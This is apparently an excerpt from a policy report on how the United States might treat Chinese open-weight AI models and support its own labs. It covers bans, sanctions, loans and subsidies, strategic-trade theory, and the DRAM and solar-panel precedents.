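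Any rule based on nationality also has to define what counts as a Chinese model. An Anysphere employee said that only about a quarter of the computing power used to train Composer 2 went into the Kimi base, and that the rest was Cursor's own training. Qwen has more than 100,000 variants, and Nvidia distilled much of its Nemotron series from Chinese models. If a rule required a label on any model trained on a Chinese model's answers, some of the main American alternatives would need one. A rule that covered only unmodified models would let a company avoid the label with a little extra training.

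### A general ban

Some people in Washington would go further and keep Chinese models off American infrastructure. A ban would not stop criminals from using open-weight models in attacks, because they can download the weights abroad and will ignore the law. If that danger justified a ban, it would also justify banning equally capable American open-weight models. The fear of dependence is specific to China, but a company that has downloaded the weights can keep them and switch to another supplier for its next model. The remaining concern is hidden behaviour in the models, which might justify a ban in power stations or weapons factories but hardly in a restaurant-delivery company.

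Opponents also include AI customers and investors. The start-ups that wrote to the administration in July called a cut-off a tax, and the investor Bill Gurley argued in the Washington Post that licensing and containing open models would violate the free-market principles behind American innovation, according to Fedasiuk. These objections are strongest against a ban, but strong sanctions against copying could have a similar effect. Just Security, which supports sanctions, warns that freezing a Chinese developer's property would raise hard questions for American companies that have built products on the developer's open weights, because it licenses the weights to them. It recommends licences for existing users and time to wind down, without which sanctions on Moonshot could also hurt Cursor.

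China's Ministry of Commerce said on 9 September that it would take "resolute countermeasures" if Washington suppressed Chinese AI companies on the pretext of countering distillation, as Chen and Li reported. The ministry did not specify the countermeasures. After the disclosure plan became public, the Chinese embassy promised only to safeguard Chinese companies' rights and interests. Better account checks and guidance on sharing information give Beijing little to retaliate against. Blacklisting Alibaba, however, would affect one of China's largest companies just as the two governments decide whether to renew their truce.

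## Public support for leading labs, and the case for leaving it to the market

Chip controls and sanctions are meant to weaken the follower. A government can instead strengthen the leading labs by buying from them, lending to them, paying for the power they use or exempting them from rules. By December 2026 the United States was doing some of this, but most of the money went to electricity companies.

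### What support exists

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even at the maximum, the four contracts are worth less than 1 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic now take in each year. The income isn't secure either. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the company refused to let its technology be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's Sam Altman proposes giving Trump administration 5% equity stake*.

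Federal energy loans are much larger. The Energy Department can lend more than $300 billion across four programmes, and in its strategic plan it gives winning the AI race as one of the reasons, according to Mondaq's *DOE's New Strategic Plan Sets An Expansive Course For Energy Dominance Financing*. In June 2026 the department offered $17.5 billion in loans towards ten large nuclear reactors (Walton, 2026, *DOE offers $17.5B in loans to help build 10 large nuclear reactors*). In July it lent a Texas utility up to $3.26 billion for about 100 transmission projects, which Patteson (2026), in *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid*, linked to demand from data centres. It has also offered some of its own land for private data centres.

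These are loans, so the subsidy is only the interest the borrower saves. If a federal loan is one percentage point cheaper than a private one, borrowing $5 billion from the government saves $50 million a year. The borrower might also have gone ahead without the loan. In October the department conditionally offered the power company Constellation up to $5 billion to add nearly 1.1 gigawatts at eight nuclear plants. But Google and Amazon had already signed 20-year agreements supporting almost all of that capacity, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE offers Constellation up to $5B for nuclear uprates* (2026).

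OpenAI has asked for more direct help. In October 2025 it wanted Congress to extend a 35 per cent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, servers and grid equipment, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). A $10 billion data centre that fully qualified would save its owner $3.5 billion in tax. OpenAI also proposed grants or loan guarantees under the Defense Production Act, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025).

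Guarantees became a public issue on 5 November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen" (Tangermann, *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*). She said that guarantees could greatly reduce the cost of borrowing, according to Stocktwits' *No Federal Bailout for AI, Says David Sacks* (2025). Borrowing would cost less because taxpayers would repay the lenders if OpenAI couldn't. Suppose a lab borrows $10 billion and has a one in five chance of defaulting, in which case its lenders would recover half their money. Guaranteeing the loan would have an expected cost of $1 billion, even though the Treasury would pay nothing at first.

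Friar soon said that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that "if one fails, others will take its place" (Newsio (2025)). He favoured easier permits and more power generation instead. On 7 November officials said that a backstop was not on the table, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). Business Day (2025) reported that Altman repeated the request for the tax credit the same day. In January, Senator Warren accused OpenAI of "privatizing profits" while looking for ways to pass the cost of failure to the public (Senator Warren's office (2026)).

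A government can buy an equity stake in a company or be given one. Washington paid $8.9 billion for 10 per cent of Intel in August 2025. In 2026 OpenAI proposed giving the government 5 per cent of its own shares, worth about $42.6 billion, under a plan for equal stakes in all the leading American developers, according to *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that the labs may want such a deal as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. If a ban on Chinese models raised OpenAI's value by a tenth, the government's stake would gain about $4.3 billion, but the government's accounts would not show the higher prices that American users paid. Anthropic has instead pledged 5 per cent of its shares to its own fund, subject to shareholders' approval, according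 to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*.

The government can also support labs by relieving them of rules, which costs the Treasury nothing. Abiri recounts that in May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which supporters said the country needed to beat China, but it did not become law. Relief from antitrust law is a separate request. Amodei wrote in a September 2026 essay that it would help if the government mediated or enabled talks between labs on slowing down, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). Competitors who agreed on a pace without the government's involvement could be breaking antitrust law.

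Public money for American open-weight models is small. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation committed $75 million, and Nvidia $77 million, to a five-year programme of open models at the Allen Institute for AI, a combined total of about $30 million a year.

### How a subsidy can shift profit

The best-known theoretical case for supporting a national champion is *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry*, which James Brander and Barbara Spencer published in 1985. An export subsidy normally costs a country more than it brings in, because foreign buyers get much of the money as lower prices. Brander and Spencer showed that a subsidy can bring in more than it costs when only a few companies sell a product and each earns more than it needs to stay in business, because the subsidy can move some of that extra profit from a foreign company to a domestic one.

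Suppose one American and one Chinese lab sell to buyers in other countries, and each unit costs $4 to serve. The price starts at $16 and falls by $1 for each unit the two labs sell, so each lab limits its capacity to keep the price up. Without subsidies, each lab sells 4 units at $8 and makes a profit of $16.

Now suppose the United States pays its lab $3 for each unit it sells. Selling 6 units becomes profitable for the lab, and the Chinese lab responds by cutting its sales to 3. The price falls to $7. Not counting the subsidy, the American lab's profit is 6 × $3, or $18. The subsidy is a transfer from taxpayers to the lab, so it cancels out, and the country gains $2 compared with no subsidy. The Chinese lab's profit falls to $9.

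The table gives each country's profit after deducting any subsidy.

| | China pays nothing | China pays $3 a unit |
|---|---|---|
| United States pays nothing | US $16, China $16 | US $9, China $18 |
| United States pays $3 a unit | US $18, China $9 | US $10, China $10 |

Each country does better by paying, whatever the other does, but if both pay, both are worse off than if neither had. Buyers in other countries gain $18 because the price falls to $6, while the two countries lose $12 between them.

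The figures in the right-hand column are also the argument for answering Chinese subsidies with American ones. A Chinese subsidy costs the United States $7, and an American subsidy recovers only $1 of that.

Another argument for support, from Arrow, is that private companies do too little research because others can use the results. But a government that wants the benefit for its own country needs the knowledge to stay there. In a 1994 study of memory-chip makers, Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found that companies learned as much from foreign rivals' production as from domestic rivals'. If AI research spreads in the same way, subsidising it is good for the world but gives the United States little advantage over China.

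### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions

The profit-shifting argument needs few competitors, lasting profits, a well-informed government and no retaliation.

American labs compete with one another as well as with China, so a subsidy to all of them partly helps each take sales from the others. With the same demand and costs, but with Sacks's five American companies and six Chinese ones, the best possible subsidy raises the American total only from $5.00 to $5.14. With three American labs, the total rises from $4.32 to $5.14, a gain of $0.82, which is still less than the $2 gain in the original example. A subsidy to a single lab could shift more profit, but some of it would come from the other American labs.

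Profits may not last either. Evans (2026) argues in *12 July 2026* that the leading labs overtake each other every month or two and that none has a lasting lead. Townhall expected OpenAI to lose about $14 billion in 2026, while Tunguz (2026) wrote in July that Anthropic was about to report its first profitable quarter. Investors evidently expect large profits later, and they could be right. In Wossnig's model, an importing country's payments to foreign AI owners roughly double if those owners gain pricing power.

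The subsidy worked in the example because the Chinese lab reduced its sales. Moonshot might do that, but its weights are open, and the independent companies that host its models need only cover their own costs and have no reason to reduce sales. The result also depends on companies competing through capacity. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman showed in 1986 that if companies compete by setting prices, the best policy is usually to tax the domestic company, because the tax raises its price and encourages the rival to raise prices too. AI developers compete in both ways, so it is uncertain whether a subsidy or a tax would be the right policy.

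The government would also have to choose the right subsidy. In the original example, $3 a unit is best, $6 brings no gain, and anything more causes a loss. Officials would need to know the labs' costs and predict Chinese responses. CAISI can measure what models do, but that takes different skills from estimating costs and predicting responses. Washington's handling of Anthropic's models in June 2026 is not encouraging. The government ordered the company to stop foreigners from using them, and Anthropic, unable to tell foreigners from Americans, shut out everyone. The government lifted the controls within weeks. Evans (2026), in *5 July 2026*, called the process "a mess", with no due process or repeatability.

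AI most clearly fails the condition that other governments not retaliate, since China already subsidises AI and can increase its support. The governments of countries that buy American AI can respond too. Wossnig finds that a digital-services tax, or a withholding tax on payments abroad, can capture AI profits that ordinary corporate taxes mostly miss. Britain or France could therefore tax away some of what the United States had gained from a subsidy.

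Profit-shifting is therefore a weak argument for subsidising the leading labs. The better arguments concern research that everyone can use and security benefits that private buyers don't pay for.

### The case for the market

The argument for leaving the outcome to competition runs as follows:

1. Close rivals make the leading labs improve.
2. Those labs can already raise the money they need.
3. Officials are bad at choosing which companies to back.
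4. Companies that ask for protection profit from it, so their requests are poor evidence of the public interest.
5. Protection raises costs for every user.

Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, made the free-market case for open models in the July article that Fedasiuk cites. Cheaper models help the kinds of companies he invests in, and he has been frank about such interests. On the move to spread AI spending across more suppliers, he told Newcomer (2026), "Anyone not at the model layer wants this to happen."

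In support of the first premise, Tunguz points out that OpenAI has halved the cost of running its models, and that other developers increased their efforts after Anthropic released Fable. But he invests in software companies, and he can't show what would have happened without open models. Work by Aghion and colleagues suggests that competition speeds up innovation only up to a point. Faster progress also has a downside if it leaves less time for safety, as Amodei fears.

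The evidence for the second premise is much stronger. Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* lists a $122 billion funding round for OpenAI and rounds of $30 billion and $65 billion for Anthropic, which then listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. The three rounds total $217 billion. However, MGX, which Abu Dhabi set up with its state fund Mubadala as a founding partner, invested in all three, so "the market" already includes a foreign government. Investors also have less reason to fund research that they don't expect to be profitable, such as finding flaws in the software of a hospital that can't afford the work.

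Private funding could also run out. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, argues that failure is normal in technology and that no technology company is too big to fail. This is a convincing argument against bailing out shareholders, but it is less convincing for lenders if labs and data centres borrow so much that one default damages others.

The record of the Energy Department's lending office supports both sides of the third premise. The office guaranteed a $535 million loan to the solar company Solyndra, which went bankrupt in 2011. It also lent $465 million to Tesla, which repaid the loan early, in 2013. Government purchases have a better record. The American military and space programmes bought nearly all the integrated circuits sold in the early 1960s, when the chips were too expensive for most other customers. Officials had to know what they needed but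 didn't have to predict which company would dominate the market.

The fourth premise comes from public choice, the study of politics through the interests of those involved. Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with much to gain organise more easily than large groups whose members each lose a little. Suppose a measure costs 100 million users $20 each and gives three labs $500 million each. The country loses $500 million overall, but each lab has far more reason to lobby for the measure than any user has to oppose it. George Stigler added in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Townhall's example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in 40 years.

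Sacks made this charge in September, accusing Amodei of wanting to form a cartel. He also disputed the independence of METR, an evaluation group that Amodei had suggested as an outside evaluator. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and Anthropic has hired Accenture as another evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A contract that large gives Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

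On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, with five principles for legislation. According to HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, they include compulsory tests before a lab trains or uses a new frontier model, and a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves. A fixed compliance cost of $10 million a year would be trivial for a lab with $50 billion in revenue but would take a tenth of the revenue of a start-up with $100 million. Rules could exempt small developers, though, and the limit on self-improvement would restrict Anthropic too. Amodei says the company has already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

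His opponents also have money at stake. Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God* observes that, among the companies that signed the July letter in defence of open weights, Nvidia sells chips, Dell sells servers, and Palantir would like its customers to depend less on any one model. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* reports that the investor Gavin Baker said lower margins for the labs would benefit every other part of the industry. Sacks is also a venture capitalist. Artzi (2026) argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest has distorted the debate on all sides. Self-interest is a good reason to check a company's claims, but it doesn't show which side is right, since both sides have it.

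The fifth premise is sound for restrictions that remove a cheaper product, but not for every form of support, since a subsidised lab might charge less. The most important reply is that a low price may not reflect the harm to others from hacking or a stronger Chinese military. That could justify a measure aimed at the harm, but it justifies protecting a lab's income only if the income reduces the harm.

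In an essay, Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) accepts only part of the market case. She calls a ban on Chinese open-weight models indefensible and expects chip controls to gain American companies a few years at most. But she wants the United States to "out-build" China by investing heavily in talent, computing power and infrastructure. If private investors are already paying for most of that building, as they are for Constellation's plants, public money should go to what they don't fund. Rostoum discloses no stake in an AI company in the essay.

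### Memory chips after 1986

Two earlier disputes show how protection and open competition can turn out. The first concerned DRAM, the chips computers use as working memory. In the mid-1980s the price of an older type fell from about $3.50 to as little as 35 cents within 18 months as Japanese producers expanded. Most American producers, including Intel, gave up DRAM.

In September 1986 the United States and Japan agreed that Japanese companies would not sell chips below "fair market values", which the Commerce Department calculated from each company's costs. Japan also accepted a goal that foreign companies would hold 20 per cent of its chip market within five years. In April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, saying that Japan had not kept its promises.

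The advertised price of memory then rose from roughly $130 a megabyte in late 1987 to about $500 during 1988, according to data collected by the computer scientist John McCallum. At those prices, the memory for a two-megabyte computer cost about $740 more. Large manufacturers paid less than the advertised price, but the increase hurt them too. Apple raised its computer prices in 1988, and its profit fell the next year because it had stocked up on expensive chips.

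The agreement caused only part of the increase, since demand for computers was booming and producers were switching to a new generation of chips. But its minimum prices made it easier for Japanese companies to restrict output, and those companies earned most of the extra profit because they made most of the chips. High prices also helped South Korea's Samsung, which the agreement did not cover. By 1992 Samsung was the world's largest DRAM maker.

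Supporters can point to Micron, an American company that still makes DRAM. The agreement may have helped it survive, and the United States would probably spend a lot today to have such a company. But the agreement mostly failed to restore the American industry. It raised costs for American computer makers and helped foreign competitors more than domestic ones.

### Solar panels

Solar panel prices fell and stayed low. Around 2010 Chinese state banks offered panel makers credit lines worth tens of billions of dollars, though the companies drew only part of the money. Panels cost about $4 per watt of capacity in 2008, less than $1 in 2012 and about 10 cents in 2024. The price of panels for a five-kilowatt roof system therefore fell from about $20,000 to about $500. Chinese subsidies were only one cause, along with cheaper silicon, better factories and the growth in demand that German subsidies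 had started.

Western solar producers did badly. Evergreen Solar and Solyndra failed in 2011, and Germany's Q-Cells, once the largest maker of solar cells, failed in 2012. In China, Suntech's main subsidiary went bankrupt in 2013 despite cheap credit.

In 2012 the United States imposed anti-dumping duties of 18 to 250 per cent on Chinese solar cells, and smaller duties to offset Chinese subsidies. Much of the production for the American market moved to South-East Asia, and in 2025 the United States imposed duties of up to 3,521 per cent on solar imports from there. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2022 that China had more than 80 per cent of world capacity at every main stage of solar panel production. American panel assembly grew quickly only after Congress introduced generous production subsidies that year.

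Most of the world benefited from this, because buyers got very cheap clean power, partly at Chinese taxpayers' expense. Western countries, however, lost factories, suppliers and skilled workers that were expensive to replace. The market case is right about what users gained, but, as its opponents argue, new companies did not simply take the failed ones' place.

Unlike memory chips and solar panels, some AI models can be downloaded for free, so customs officers can't impose a minimum price on them. Washington could stop American companies from using these models, but competitors abroad would still have them, much as foreign computer makers could benefit when memory was more expensive in the United States. The leading labs are also in a far stronger position than Western panel makers were, with nearly ten times the AI revenue of their main Chinese competitors combined. But dependence could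 develop faster with AI, because a downloaded model can be out of date within months, even though it keeps running, while a panel can work for 25 years without its manufacturer. Cheap AI models can also help people carry out cyberattacks, a risk that is far smaller with cheap panels.

### Protecting a capability and paying for open models

Sacks's reply to OpenAI depends on distinguishing the company from the capability that matters, which is the country's ability to train and run frontier models. That requires researchers, chips, power and know-how. If OpenAI failed, its data centres would remain and its researchers could join Google or Anthropic. A bailout would protect its investors, but it would do little for the capability unless the remaining companies couldn't absorb those people and assets. In solar manufacturing, the remaining companies often couldn't, because they were failing too.

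Support for a capability should therefore be open to any company that can do the work. Better power grids, research grants and competitive government purchasing are open in this way. The tax credit that OpenAI wants would also cover its competitors, but it would be worth most to the companies that build the largest data centres, whether or not they needed help.

Public funding for American open-weight models would have a different effect from funding the leading labs, which would keep their results secret and sell access to them. A published model would let universities examine the weights, and give companies and federal agencies an alternative to Qwen or Kimi without the risk that Beijing instructs the developer. Competition from it might reduce the leading labs' earnings. Buyers would save little, because they can already download good Chinese models for free. They would mainly gain models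 they can trust and a supply that would continue if Chinese developers stopped publishing weights.

Such a model need not be very expensive. Z.ai spent $216 million on research computing, according to its filings, and the proposed tax credit on a single $10 billion data centre would cover that 16 times over. Salaries and data would cost extra, and an American programme that couldn't distil Claude might need more computing power than Z.ai did. The programme would probably need far more than the $30 million a year that the Allen Institute is getting.

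But the government might be paying for something that companies would do anyway. Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI already publish weights, and AI Central's *Cui Bono* reports that Nvidia and Palantir are building open-weight models for federal agencies. After 1987 the government gave about $100 million a year to Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers. Irwin and Klenow estimated in 1996 that Sematech's members cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year. Some of that cut probably avoided duplicated work, but a subsidy is supposed to increase research. A grant for open models should therefore pay for what companies rarely publish, such as training data and complete methods.

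Open models also help rivals and criminals, though how much depends on what they can already download. An open model no better at hacking than GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 would add little danger, while one as capable as Mythos would take away the months that defenders now have to prepare. The case for public funding is therefore much stronger for an open model that matches the followers than for one that matches the leaders.
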